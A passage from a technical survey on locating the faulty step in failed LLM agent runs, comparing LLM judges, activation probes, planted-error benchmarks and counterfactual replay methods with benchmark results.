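Tracing a wrong value back through the run is not enough to show whether a component broke its specification. *BLADE* (2026) argues that showing which steps depend on which does not establish responsibility. An investigator should also ask what an agent received, how it used that information and whether its decisions met the task's requirements. The model in step 3 received 50 rows and counted them correctly. Whether it should have warned that there might be more depends on its instructions.

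Answerability depends on what people knew. Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility that, before acting, the person could have expected to bear. In their example, a doctor's treatment causes the death of a patient with high blood pressure, but the doctor's degree of blame is zero if the doctor had no idea of the danger. A lawyer could reply that the danger was well documented and the doctor should have known about it, which would make the blame high. Chockler and Halpern add that a moral judgement would also have to consider the doctor's intentions and the available alternatives.

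The same reasoning applies to whoever wrote the clinic's query prompt. That person should have allowed for the 50-row limit if the tool's documentation stated it; if it didn't, more of the blame belongs to the people who published the tool. Someone also decided that a format check was enough, and may have known that nothing else in the pipeline would detect a missing patient. A trace records none of this, so the clinic would have to look for it in design documents and messages between staff.

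## Finding the step by reading the trace

Even with a complete trace and an agreed definition of the cause, somebody has to find the step. The three experts who labelled Who&When needed almost half an hour per run. Researchers have therefore tried using a judge, a model that reads a trace and identifies the step at fault.

### Three ways to question a judge

Zhang and colleagues compared three procedures in 2025. In the all-at-once procedure, the judge receives the task and the whole log, then names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step procedure, the judge sees the log one step at a time and stops at the first step it considers a mistake. In binary search, the judge says which half of the log contains the mistake, receives only that half, and repeats this until one step is left.

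The procedures differ in how much text the judge reads. For a log of n equal-length steps, the judge reads n steps in all-at-once and just under 2n in binary search (n + n/2 + n/4 and so on). In step-by-step, it rereads the earlier steps each time, so it can read up to n(n + 1)/2 steps, or about 25 times the length of a 50-step log. On the long runs in Who&When, all-at-once used an average of 17,106 tokens, binary search 34,659 and step-by-step 87,720. Step-by-step used only about five times as many tokens as all-at-once, probably because it often stopped early.

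Stopping early is also the main weakness of judging step by step. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, its chance of reaching a mistake at step 20 is 0.95¹⁹, or 38%. Binary search needs about six choices to narrow 50 steps to one, and the judge cannot go back after a wrong choice. If each choice is right 85% of the time, all six are right in 38% of runs. An all-at-once judge avoids both problems but has to pick one step out of a long text.

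In the clinic example, an all-at-once judge given the correct number, 120, might well identify step 3 as the error, because the false sentence first appears there. A step-by-step judge would check the query first, but would find no error in it unless it had information about the 50-row limit.

The best results in 2025 were 53.5% for naming the responsible agent, using all-at-once, and 14.2% for naming the step, using step-by-step. Both figures are averages across short and long runs, with and without the correct answer to the task. On the same average, all-at-once named the right step 8.7% of the time, which is worse than the roughly 11.6% expected from choosing a step at random.

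Using all-at-once to choose the agent and then step-by-step to search only that agent's steps raised accuracy on the long runs from 7.9% to 12.3%, and used 149,177 tokens per run. Across all the long runs, the agent each procedure identified most often was also the one most often at fault in the human labels, so a team could have learned which agent to improve first even though most of the identified steps were wrong.

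### Results with newer models

The judge in those tests was GPT-4o, and current models do much better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on part of Who&When. The short runs averaged 9 steps and the long ones 29.

| Judge | Agent, short runs (%) | Step, short runs (%) | Agent, long runs (%) | Step, long runs (%) |
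|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9 | 50.8 | 57.1 | 25.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1 | 42.9 | 67.9 | 28.6 |

These percentages are based on 63 short runs and 28 long ones. Claude Opus 5 found the step in 32 of the short runs and 10 of the long ones. With so few runs, the 95% intervals are wide, at roughly 39% to 63% for the short runs and 21% to 54% for the long ones. Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 differ by only one long run. The table supports the conclusion that judges have improved a lot since 2025, but it can't establish which of these models is best.

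*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the three basic procedures with three other recent models, on all 184 Who&When runs and on 300 runs from Who&When Pro, a later benchmark in which researchers planted the errors. These are the results with GLM-5.2, including those for two more elaborate methods.

| Method | Agent (%) | Exact step (%) | Within one step (%) | Exact step, planted errors (%) |
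|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | 62.5 | 17.9 | 46.7 | 69.7 |
| Step-by-step | 46.7 | 27.2 | 41.3 | 69.0 |
| Binary search | 54.9 | 31.5 | 44.6 | 64.3 |
| AgentRx | 59.8 | 38.6 | 51.6 | 68.0 |
| DeFA | 72.3 | 52.7 | 57.1 | 80.3 |

The all-at-once method identified the exact labelled step in 17.9% of the Who&When runs and was within one step of it in 46.7%. The judge may have found the right passage but given the wrong step number, or it may have chosen a neighbouring step, such as the instruction that led to the mistake. The gap was smaller for the step-by-step method, which does not require the judge to pick a step number out of a long log. A developer who reads the steps around the judge's answer would find the labelled step much more often than the judge identifies it exactly.

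### Making the judge show its evidence

In *RAFFLES* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2025), a method developed at the bank Capital One, the judge proposes a step and gives separate reasons for thinking that it is a mistake, that it is the earliest serious one, and that correcting it would have made the run succeed. Three model-based evaluators each examine one of those claims and return a confidence score from 0 to 100. A simple rule gives a fourth score for whether the proposed step matches the log. If the total is above 350, the process ends. Otherwise the judge receives the criticism and tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds.

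With Claude Sonnet 4, RAFFLES found the labelled step in 51.6% of short Who&When runs, compared with 29.4% for a single reading. On the long runs, it found the step in 22.4%, compared with 3.4% for a single reading, and more rounds raised RAFFLES's accuracy to 27.6%. A nine-turn run cost about 12 cents and took 16 seconds.

The evaluators use the same kind of model as the judge, so they can make the same mistakes. In about a fifth of short runs and a sixth of long ones, the same wrong answer persisted through every round because the evaluators were confident in it.

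Before the judge chooses a step, AgentRx gives it more specific evidence by looking for rules that the run broke and checking each violation. In the clinic, one rule might be that the list must include every overdue patient, but checking it would require the missing count.

DeFA instead marks suspicious steps, traces where each one got its information and how later steps used it, and gives these links to a final judge. In one Who&When run, an agent retrieved a film ranking at step 12. At step 16, another agent compared two rankings but left out *Demon Slayer*, although it was in the retrieved table. Step 19 then answered that the rankings shared five films, when they shared six. Following the links back from the wrong answer and checking step 16 against step 12 showed that the retrieval was correct and the error began at step 16.

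These links account for much of DeFA's accuracy. When Deng and colleagues kept the same candidate steps and their text but removed the links between them, accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. Even with the links, DeFA found the labelled step only 17.2% of the time in runs of 33 to 130 steps.

### Learning from other runs

A trace is easier to interpret when compared with other runs of the same pipeline. FAMAS, a method by Ge, Xie and colleagues, repeats the task and uses the variation across runs to estimate how suspicious each action is. If the clinic ran its pipeline 20 times in a test environment and 10 runs failed, the query that fetches only one page might appear in all 10 failures and in none of the successes. The format check would appear in every run, so it would not look suspicious.

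Zhu, Hong and colleagues list FAMAS's published accuracy as 23.8% on short Who&When runs and 41.4% on long ones, which is lower than RAFFLES on the short runs but higher on the long ones. This comparison is rough because the two methods used different models. FAMAS also needs runs that differ from each other. If the model wrote the same query every time, all 20 runs would fail, and comparing them would not show which step caused the failure.

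Other researchers train a model specifically to find faulty steps. AgenTracer gets its training examples by planting errors in runs, and by changing steps and replaying what follows. Its 8-billion-parameter tracer was more accurate on Who&When than larger general-purpose models.

A trained method can work without a language model. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) represents each step by its words and word fragments. From labelled failures, the method learns how the faulty step's wording differs from the other steps' wording in the same run. It then scores each step separately and picks the one with the highest score. This takes about 9 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

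Some methods learn what successful runs look like and flag departures, so they don't need failure labels. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) record the agent's activations, the numbers inside the model, just before each action. They calculate the average and spread of these numbers over successful runs. They guess that the fault is at the step furthest from the average, and use that step's distance as the score for the whole run.

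This method detects failed runs better than it locates the fault. A failed customer-service run scored higher than a successful one about 79% of the time, but in three sets of runs the method identified the labelled step in only 12%, 31% and 53% of failures. When failures are rare, most alarms can be false. If 5% of runs fail and the team accepts alarms on 10% of good runs, only a quarter of the alarms are for failed runs.

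*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that somebody has to verify the successful runs and that these runs can become outdated as the agent or its tasks change. At the clinic, runs made while the list still fit on one page would have succeeded, so a model trained on them would learn that the faulty query was normal.

### Information inside small models

A judge might name the wrong step even though its activations contain evidence of the right one. Zheng and colleagues tested this on seven small open models using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. They recorded the activations at the end of each step, trained a probe to separate labelled faulty steps from the others, and had it pick the highest-scoring step in new runs.

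With Qwen 7B, the best of three prompting procedures identified the right step in 14.3% of short runs, while the probe on the same model's activations identified it in 47.6%. In long runs, the figures were 7.1% and 28.6%. The probes beat prompting on step accuracy for all seven models.

Zheng and colleagues then tried to make the models use this information. They identified attention heads (components that select earlier text for the model to use) that tended to focus on the faulty step, and others that influenced the answer. Feeding the first group's selection into the second raised Qwen 7B's accuracy on short runs to 30.2%, so the information can at least partly affect the answer.

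The comparison with prompting favours the probes, because they were trained on labelled failures from the same benchmark and the prompted models were not. A probe could learn patterns of wording or position that correlate with the label without analysing the mistake. Duan and colleagues found the labelled step in 37.5% of 126 short Who&When runs using only words and word fragments, while the probes found it in 36.5% to 47.6% of short runs. The test splits differ, but much of the gap between probing and prompting might come from training on labels.

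Findings also differ on how clearly activations mark the fault. *ReCast* found only limited separation between faulty steps and others in the raw activations, and had to transform the activations to make them useful. The small models do seem to contain more evidence of the fault than shows in their answers, but how much more is uncertain.

### The kind of failure

Once a developer has found the step, a failure taxonomy can help classify the mistake. The best known is MAST, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). According to Huo and colleagues, MAST distinguishes 14 kinds of failure, based on more than 1,600 traces, and suggests that poor coordination and system design do as much harm as the mistakes of individual models.

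A taxonomy is most useful for comparing many failures. If half of a team's failed runs lacked a proper check of the result, the team has a reason to add one everywhere, even if it can't locate the fault in each run. But a failure's category doesn't identify the step where it began. "Inadequate checking" would describe the clinic's failure reasonably well without showing that the query requested only one page.

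Judges are often worse at naming the kind of error than at finding the step where it occurred. On the 300 runs with planted errors, the three basic procedures found the step in 64% to 72% of cases but named the kind correctly in only 24% to 28%. DeFA reached 34% to 41%. Reading less of the trace can help. With the choice of step held fixed, Duan and colleagues' classifier got the agent, step and kind all correct in 77.5% of runs when it used only the chosen step, and in 69.3% when it used the whole trace. Later steps contain consequences of the error, which can look like errors of another kind.

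### Planted errors leave traces of their own

Human labels are expensive and open to dispute, so some benchmarks create failures by introducing an error at a known step. *Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) replays a successful run exactly up to some point, gives the model an extra instruction that makes it err at the next step, and then lets the run continue. This produced 12,326 failed runs involving text, images and video.

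Planted errors can also be easy to find from wording alone, without tracing what went wrong in the run. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a classifier on word counts, with more weight on words that appear in few steps. It scored each step separately, without access to the task or the rest of the run. In ALFAgent, a system that plays text-based household games, it found the planted error in all 311 runs. Given only the agent's written reasoning, it found 95.2% of the errors in 3,276 runs of smolagents, a general agent framework. GPT-4.1, which was given the whole run, found 58.8% of the ALFAgent errors.

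One ALFAgent error shows why these scores are suspicious. The agent reports that a book is ready to be placed, although an earlier step shows that it has not found the book. A reader would normally need that earlier step to know the claim is false. The classifier identified the faulty step without it, and its largest weights were on ordinary words such as "already", "so" and "now".

The injection method may explain this. A model instructed to make a mistake writes one step, and a model doing the task normally writes the steps around it, so the wording can differ. In ALFAgent, the injection also left the resumed steps without written reasoning, so the planted error was the last step with reasoning in 310 of the 311 runs.

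A judge trained on such data can learn to look for the clue. Xu and Gao trained two small Qwen models on the ALFAgent labels, and both found at least 99.7% of the errors, about 41 percentage points more than GPT-4.1. Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error, without changing the error. The share of errors found by the trained judges fell by between 31 and 99 points. It fell by 4 points for GPT-4.1 and 9 for Claude Sonnet 5, which were not trained on the labels.

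The audit shows that a judge can score high on these runs without comparing steps, and that training on them can teach the wrong lesson. It does not show that ordinary judges score well by following these clues. Xu and Gao also acknowledge that some planted mistakes may be obvious from the faulty step alone, in which case the word classifier could be picking up real evidence. Their word test covers only two of the benchmark's eight text systems because the other six do not record reasoning.

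Duan and colleagues tested whether their method, trained on Who&When Pro, carried over to other agent frameworks. The method found the exact step in 90.9% of runs when it had seen other runs from the same frameworks. When they left the tested framework out of training, accuracy fell to 49.0%, no better than always naming the last step (49.4%). Averaging over frameworks instead of runs gives 55.0%, so the method had learned something general, but much of its success depended on the particular framework.

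### When the last step is usually right

Guessing can also score well on a benchmark because of how it is labeled. Naagarajan and Streif built a set of failures from tau-bench, the predecessor of the tau2-bench customer-service tests. In three groups of runs, always naming the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time.

These errors occurred naturally. In most of the runs, the agent gave up before finishing, for example by handing the customer over to a human. No action had made the goal unreachable, so there was no decisive step in the strict sense. The labelling rule marked the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failures from one model and found an action that made success impossible in only 66 of them (11.1%). When they scored only failures with such an action, naming the last step did little better than chance.

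A judge can also score lower here because it uses a different definition of the decisive step. On one group of runs, Mistral-Small-24B identified the labelled step in 41%. After Naagarajan and Streif told it that giving up counted as the decisive step, it identified the labelled step in 85%. Before that, it had apparently been identifying an earlier cause, which is probably what a developer would want.

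They propose reporting how much a method improves on the best rule that uses position alone. On this measure, their own methods showed no improvement on runs where the agent gave up. The failing step is harder to guess from position in Who&When, where the best position rules are right on only 16% of short runs and 12% of long ones. RAFFLES is right on 51.6% of short runs, more than three times as many. On long runs, none of the three basic procedures scored above 8.8% with GPT-4o in 2025, which is worse than always naming the last step.

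### How natural failures change the ranking

The mix of planted and natural failures can determine which method ranks first. AFTraj, another benchmark, shows a method one turn of a run at a time and scores the turn that the method names when it first raises an alarm. Xu and Gao scored the 108 planted errors and 55 natural failures in its test set separately.

| Method | All runs (%) | Natural failures (%) | Planted errors (%) |
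|---|---|---|---|
| Word classifier that sees one turn | 50.3 | 20.0 | 65.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3 | 54.5 | 48.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.7 | 54.5 | 63.9 |
| Probe on Qwen3-8B | 62.0 | 30.9 | 77.8 |

The word classifier and GPT-4.1 each got 82 runs right, but only 36 runs were right for both. The classifier did better on planted errors and much worse on natural ones, and the two differences happened to cancel out. The probe's lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro also depends on the mix of planted and natural errors. If half the failures had been natural, the probe would have scored about 54% and DeepSeek about 59%.

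Some of this may reflect the tasks rather than the origin of the errors, because all the programming failures were planted and most of the natural failures came from other agent tasks. Among the 68 failures in those other tasks, the word classifier's advantage on planted errors shrank from 46 points to 12.5, and the 95% interval included zero. In a larger sample of 468 such failures, the words of a turn still added useful information for planted errors but not for natural ones.

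Duan and colleagues saw a similar contrast with their word-based method. It found the labelled step in 27.1% of natural failures in TraceElephant, compared with the 90.9% on planted errors. It was still the best method they tested on TraceElephant, but Qwen2.5-14B, a 2024 model with no training on the benchmark, came close at 23.9%. Runs in TraceElephant are also longer, with 27 steps compared with about 6 in the planted-error benchmark, so the missing clues don't explain the whole drop.

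The scoring rule can also mislead. Aegis, a benchmark that asks which agents were at fault, gives partial credit for naming some of them. Under that rule, GPT-4.1 scored 50.0% and blaming every agent scored 49.2%. But GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set in 20.7% of conversations, compared with 1.5% for blaming every agent. That difference would matter to a developer who has to inspect each accused agent.

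### Long natural runs

Most benchmark runs are much shorter than the work that agents now do. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 natural failures from software, travel planning, web browsing and other tasks, averaging 156 steps each. People labelled the earliest serious error that the agent never repaired in each run. In the median run, another 48 steps followed that error.

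In one run, which resembles the clinic's, an agent planning a two-night trip recorded the price of one night's lodging as the total for both. A later check corrected a different mistake in the food budget but not the lodging price. A judge reading the log would see a check, a correction and a tidy final budget long after the lodging error.

The researchers tested the basic procedures, ECHO, in which several model analysts vote, and their own method, RCTA. RCTA summarises the log in segments, uses the summaries to choose suspicious steps, and then reads those steps in full. It also retrieves the instruction the agent was following, since the error may have originated there.

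| Method | Exact step, all runs (%) | Within five steps, all runs (%) | Exact step, 200-run subset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | 7.6 | 19.9 | 17.0 |
| Step-by-step | 5.3 | 16.9 | 13.0 |
| Binary search | 3.4 | 13.3 | 15.5 |
| ECHO | 13.2 | 24.7 | 18.5 |
| RCTA | 24.1 | 37.4 | 30.0 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged all 1,140 runs, and the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol judged the subset. The subset also gives equal weight to the five sources of tasks, while 60% of the full set comes from travel planning, which was harder than average. Even so, changing the model helped. With all-at-once on the subset, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 7.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 17.0%. The best score for any combination of method and model was 31.5%, from RCTA with Kimi K3.

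With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the basic procedures, ECHO and one other method scored between 30.4% and 36.4% on Who&When. The drop on LongRCA Bench cannot be attributed to length alone, because the two benchmarks also differ in their tasks and in how they divide a run into steps. Within LongRCA Bench, every method did best on the shortest group of runs, but accuracy did not fall steadily across the longer groups.

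RCTA correctly identified the responsible agent in 51.1% of runs, compared with 40.3% for a baseline that always picks the agent most often at fault in each source. Two people who labelled the same run independently agreed on the exact step only about 40% of the time, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be reasonable readings of the trace.

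## Finding the step by replaying the run

On LongRCA Bench, even the best combination of method and model found the labelled step in fewer than a third of runs. A developer cannot tell from a judge's answer alone whether it is right, but can test it by replaying the run. The developer restores the run to the moment before the suspected step, changes that step and lets the agent carry on. The new ending shows whether the change helps.

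### Restore, change, continue

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, turn this test into a benchmark for models that diagnose failed runs. For a proposed repair at step t, they:

1. Restore the system to its state just before step t.
2. Execute the replacement action instead of the agent's own, and show the agent the result.
3. Let the same agent, with the same model and settings, continue until it finishes. Repeat this k times from the same point.
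4. Go back to that point, execute the agent's original action, and let the agent continue another k times.
5. Subtract the second success rate from the first.

Estimated effect = (successes with the replacement − successes with the original action) / k

The repetition is necessary because a language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same state can lead to different endings. Like the placebo in a drug trial, the runs in step 4 show what would have happened without the treatment.

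In the clinic example, a developer could replace the query in step 1 with one that requests every page, and send the letters to a test mailbox. If nothing else went wrong, each of the five continuations would produce 120 letters. Under the placebo, the original query would fetch 50 rows every time, so all five continuations would fail. The estimated effect would be 100 percentage points.

### Why the comparison needs a placebo

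Agents behave less predictably than that. In one ReplayRCA run, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and email the customer about it. It issued the refunds, sent an inadequate email at step 43 and finished at step 44. Thirteen models each proposed a repair, and Canale and Soulis ran five continuations for each repair and each placebo.

| Models | Step | Change | Successes after the change | Successes under the placebo | Effect (points) |
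|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven models | 43 | Send a different email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-6 Luna | 43 | Send a different email | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 34 | Look up an order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 34 | Look up another order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42 | Issue a larger refund | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

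The placebo is useful at step 42, where the agent's own refund was apparently correct. When the agent continued from that point, it usually wrote an adequate email, so without a placebo, any harmless change there would have seemed to repair the run 60% of the time.

DeepSeek V4 Pro's repair succeeded in four of five continuations, against one of five under the placebo, for an estimated effect of 60 percentage points. That estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only ten continuations. If the repair had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur about a fifth of the time. A standard 95% interval runs from roughly 0 to 83 points. With 50 continuations on each side and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 42 to 72 points.

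Across the whole benchmark, 27.7% of continuations succeeded when the agent repeated its own action at a randomly chosen step. The placebo correction was smaller at the steps the models chose, where it took 4.5 points off Grok 4.7's raw success rate and 10.9 off DeepSeek V4 Pro's. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked ninth with the correction and would have ranked fourth without it.

A precaution that takes less compute is to require the repair to work twice. *VERSE* (2026), which replays recorded coding runs, counts a repair only if a second replay also solves the task. An agent that recovers on its own 20% of the time would do so twice in a row only 4% of the time.

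### What the replay changes

ReplayRCA replaces a single action, while *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) edits the plan or an instruction that a coordinating agent writes to the other agents. It splits a failed run into attempts wherever the coordinator made a new plan. A model then guesses the faulty step in each attempt, and the system runs three times from that step with the edited text. Between 18% and 28% of these reruns succeeded for a team of web research agents, depending on the set of tasks, and 49% succeeded for a system that solves maths problems.

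Ma and colleagues consider a guess validated if at least two of the three reruns succeed, and refuted if the agents carried out the new instruction at least twice but made little or no progress. In one refuted case, a model had blamed the web agent for not finding a file. The edited instruction told the agent to open the file, which it had already opened, and the reruns failed.

Depending on the tasks, 29% to 67% of guesses got neither grade and were inconclusive, often because the agents did not follow the new instruction. Some of these results revealed a missing ability that rewording the instruction could not supply. For example, one instruction told the web agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent could only scroll one screen at a time. After Ma and colleagues gave it a tool for this and improved its handling of PDF files, edited instructions repaired three of the inconclusive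 cases.

A refuted guess may still have identified a real mistake. If the clinic's run had both a short query and a wrong phone number, the run would still fail after correcting only the query, and the guess about the query would count as refuted under DoVer's rule. DoVer also has no placebo, so some reruns may have succeeded for reasons unrelated to the edit. Canale and Soulis cite another study in which unguided reruns repaired 6.90% of failures, but the rate could be quite different for DoVer's agents.

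Both designs need somebody to propose a better action. The basic test in Shah's Causal Agent Replay needs neither a proposed action nor the right answer, because it has the same model make the decision again from the same context. But like FAMAS's comparison of repeated runs, it can detect a mistake only if the model sometimes avoids it. Causal Agent Replay can also force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history or switch to another model, and any of these could expose a mistake the model makes every time.

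Shah also estimates Shapley values, which divide the blame among steps, as the earlier examples did when they split it in half. The method keeps the recorded actions for some steps, has the model decide the others again, and measures how often the run fails. An exact calculation needs this measurement for every combination of steps, which is 32 for five steps and more than a million for 20. Shah therefore samples random orders, adds the steps one at a time in each order, and averages how much each step changes the failure rate.

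In an artificial test with three steps, the run failed only if two particular steps both went wrong, and each went wrong 30% of the time when decided again. The failure rate was 9% (0.3²) when both were decided again and 100% when both were held at their recorded mistakes. The two steps should therefore split the difference of 0.91 equally, at 0.455 each. Shah's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45, with almost nothing for the third step. Shah has checked the method's accuracy only on artificial cases like this one.

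*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tests the steps of a run one after another. A model writes three small corrections for each step, and the step counts as responsible if any of them turns failure into success. Among the corrections that work, the method keeps the one that changes the fewest words. The paper reports that the method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%.

That figure is weaker evidence about causes than it appears, because CausalFlow doesn't compare corrected reruns with uncorrected ones, and its repeated tries give a run many opportunities to succeed by chance. If an uncorrected rerun succeeded 5% of the time, three independent tries at each of five steps would produce at least one success in 54% of runs. The researchers also re-executed only the programming solutions, which account for 201 of the repairs. For the other 354, a model predicted whether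 the corrected run would succeed. The researchers checked 30 of the repairs by hand from each of two web-search benchmarks and confirmed 91% and 86% of those they could decide.

The prompt that asked for corrections also contained the right answer and an instruction not to use it directly. When Bonagiri and colleagues removed the answer, the share of corrections that worked fell from 63% to 41% on one of the web-search benchmarks, but hardly changed on maths problems and rose on programming. A correction can succeed because it gives the agent the answer, even if the original step was not at fault. ReplayRCA partly guards against this by deleting or shortening any free text in the replacement action, to keep the diagnosing model from writing the agent a hint.

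Localised repair can fix fewer failures than a full rewrite. On the programming problems, CausalFlow repaired 41.2% of failures, while asking the model to criticise and rewrite its whole solution repaired 80.3%. A developer who only wants working code might prefer the rewrite, but it gives little indication of which step was wrong.

*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses replay to revise the diagnosis. A model names a suspicious step, a replay tests a patch for it, and the result is used as evidence in deciding which step to blame. On four benchmarks, this located errors more accurately than other methods that used the same model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe the patch as a repair message inserted into the recorded conversation, and say the experiments include a placebo and a patch at the wrong step. Canale and Soulis, however, write that none of the earlier replay methods they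 cite reports a placebo at the same step.

*VERSE* also removes steps from a failed coding run, then replays the reduced run and checks whether the same tests still fail. In 230 of 235 reduced runs, at least one of the agent's own edits remained. In the other five, the tests failed without any edit by the agent, which suggests that the problem was something it had not done. A method that only looks for a bad action to replace could miss such an omission.

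### Sixty-two failures in a simulated shop

ReplayRCA's runs take place in the simulated back office of an online shop, where agents compensate customers, handle product recalls and record damaged stock. The tools return five records at a time, so an agent can repeat the clinic's mistake of stopping after one page. Other traps include an outdated policy and two customers with the same name. A program checks the final refunds, stock levels and emails, so no model has to judge the result.

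To exclude failures that an agent might correct by luck, Canale and Soulis kept a run only if the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task, and if at most one of five continuations succeeded when the agent repeated its first irreversible action. This left 62 failures, averaging 66 steps. All came from small models, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced 41 of them.

In the post-hoc track, 13 models each read every failed run in full and could change one action. They knew that the run had failed but not why. (A second track tests supervisors that watch a run as it happens.) Grok 4.7 had the largest average effect, at 51.3 points, with a 95% interval from 40 to 63. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the smallest, at 32.3 points.

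The order in between means little, because none of the 78 differences between pairs of models remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Canale and Soulis estimate that they would need about 84 failures to reliably detect a 10-point difference and about 337 to detect a 5-point difference. The models' settings also differed, because a limit on output length kept the Claude models below their highest level of reasoning. With a larger limit and the highest level, Haiku's effect rose to 47.4 points, enough to move it from last place to fourth.

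A model's diagnosis of a single run varies more than its average score. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed all 62 failures a second time, it chose the same step in 74% of them. Its overall score fell by 3.5 points, but the effect on an individual run changed by 21 points on average. A developer diagnosing one failed run might therefore get a useful answer on one try and a poor one on the next.

Always choosing the last step scored very well on some labelled benchmarks but was less effective here. The effect of GPT-6.1 Sol's changes fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points when it had to change the final action, even though it could choose the replacement freely.

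Five of the failures were not fixed by any model. Canale and Soulis suggest that some failures combine several independent mistakes that a single action cannot undo. Their results fit this explanation. The average effect across models was 73.5 points in the 12 runs that lacked a refund and an adequate email, but 13.4 points in the 13 runs with three or more kinds of wrong result.

The benchmark also depends on agents that fail the same way repeatedly. Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, in 210 attempts at the compensation tasks. Only three failures recurred in fresh attempts, and in all three the agent succeeded in at least 60% of the placebo continuations. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time under the placebo, even a perfect repair can add only 20 percentage points, and detecting that gain takes far more than five continuations.

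### A repair is not always the cause

A change made long after the original mistake can still rescue a run. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips reading the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy at step 5 or issue the right amount at step 40 could repair the run, and both count under their score. Across the benchmark, replacements that made the agent read something had an average effect of 41.1 points, close to the 46.5 for those that redid the faulty operation.

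In the clinic example, someone who knew all 120 names could insert a complete list at step 3, or just before the letters went out, and every patient would get a letter. This would show that the list was incomplete by that point, but not that step 3 had made it incomplete. A repair made later in the run also has to contain more of the answer.

A run can also include several separate attempts at its task, each with its own mistake. When Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the web research runs in Who&When, they considered the human label uncertain in 14. Nine of those 14 contained several attempts, and correcting any one of them might have been enough to make the run succeed.

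Placebo runs give better evidence of where a run went wrong because they estimate the agent's own chance of success from different points. In the shop example, the agent succeeded in 0 of 5 continuations from step 34. It succeeded in 3 of 5 from step 42, after it had issued most of the refunds, and in 1 of 5 after it had sent the bad email. The drop suggests that the email did real damage, although five continuations per point are too few to be sure. The earlier rise shows that a run's prospects can improve for a while when the agent happens to get a difficult part right.

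### Does the replay match the original run?

Replay assumes that the restored state is the state the agent was in. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this assumption in a simulated environment where tool calls failed at random, either 5% or 20% of the time. They saved snapshots at 24 points, restored them, and continued with a fixed script instead of a model. The restored states matched the saved ones byte for byte, but the continuation still differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 cases at the 5% failure rate and in 20 of the 24 at the 20% rate.

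The difference came from the random number generator. A computer produces "random" numbers in a fixed sequence that depends on a starting value, called the seed. By the time of the snapshot, the live run had used up part of the sequence. The restored run had the same seed but started the sequence from the beginning, so different tool calls failed. With the position in the sequence also saved and restored, all 24 continuations matched the live run at both failure rates.

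Five restored copies matched each other in all 24 cases because they started from the same wrong position, so comparing them would not have shown the problem. The final grade would not have shown it either, because the script retried failed calls until they worked and every run got the same grade. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such differences change what a language model does.

Even when the restoration is flawed, comparison with the placebo gives a fair estimate of what the change does in the restored state, as long as both sets of continuations start from that state. But the estimate may not apply to the run that failed. Canale and Soulis address this by re-executing every recorded action in their deterministic shop and checking that each tool response is exactly the same as before.

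In ordinary benchmarks, whether a replay is faithful to the original run depends on what has to match. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) reran the recorded code of all 71 failed runs in an archive from AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps. They did this once with the benchmark's declared settings and once with the random number generator also reset before every interaction.

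| What had to match the original | Matching runs, declared settings | Matching runs, generator reset each time |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test results | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and test results | 66 | 70 |
| Test results only | 70 | 70 |

One run was too slow to finish, so its ending is unknown. Most of the mismatches under the declared settings were in the expiry times of login tokens, the strings that prove a user has logged in. A developer who cares only about the final database can probably ignore them. But a live agent reads the printed text and might react to it, so ignoring them is riskier when a model continues the run.

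A replay can pass every check and still differ in ways that affect later steps. In one AppWorld run, the replays under both settings matched the original on all three checks, but one had collected 20 different login tokens and the other had received the same token each time. Liu and Lu then added a short program that logged out and tried to use the first token again. In the replay with 20 tokens, the first token still worked and the program changed the user's playlists, while in the other it was refused because logging out had cancelled the only token. Liu and Lu chose this case to show that hidden state can matter, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

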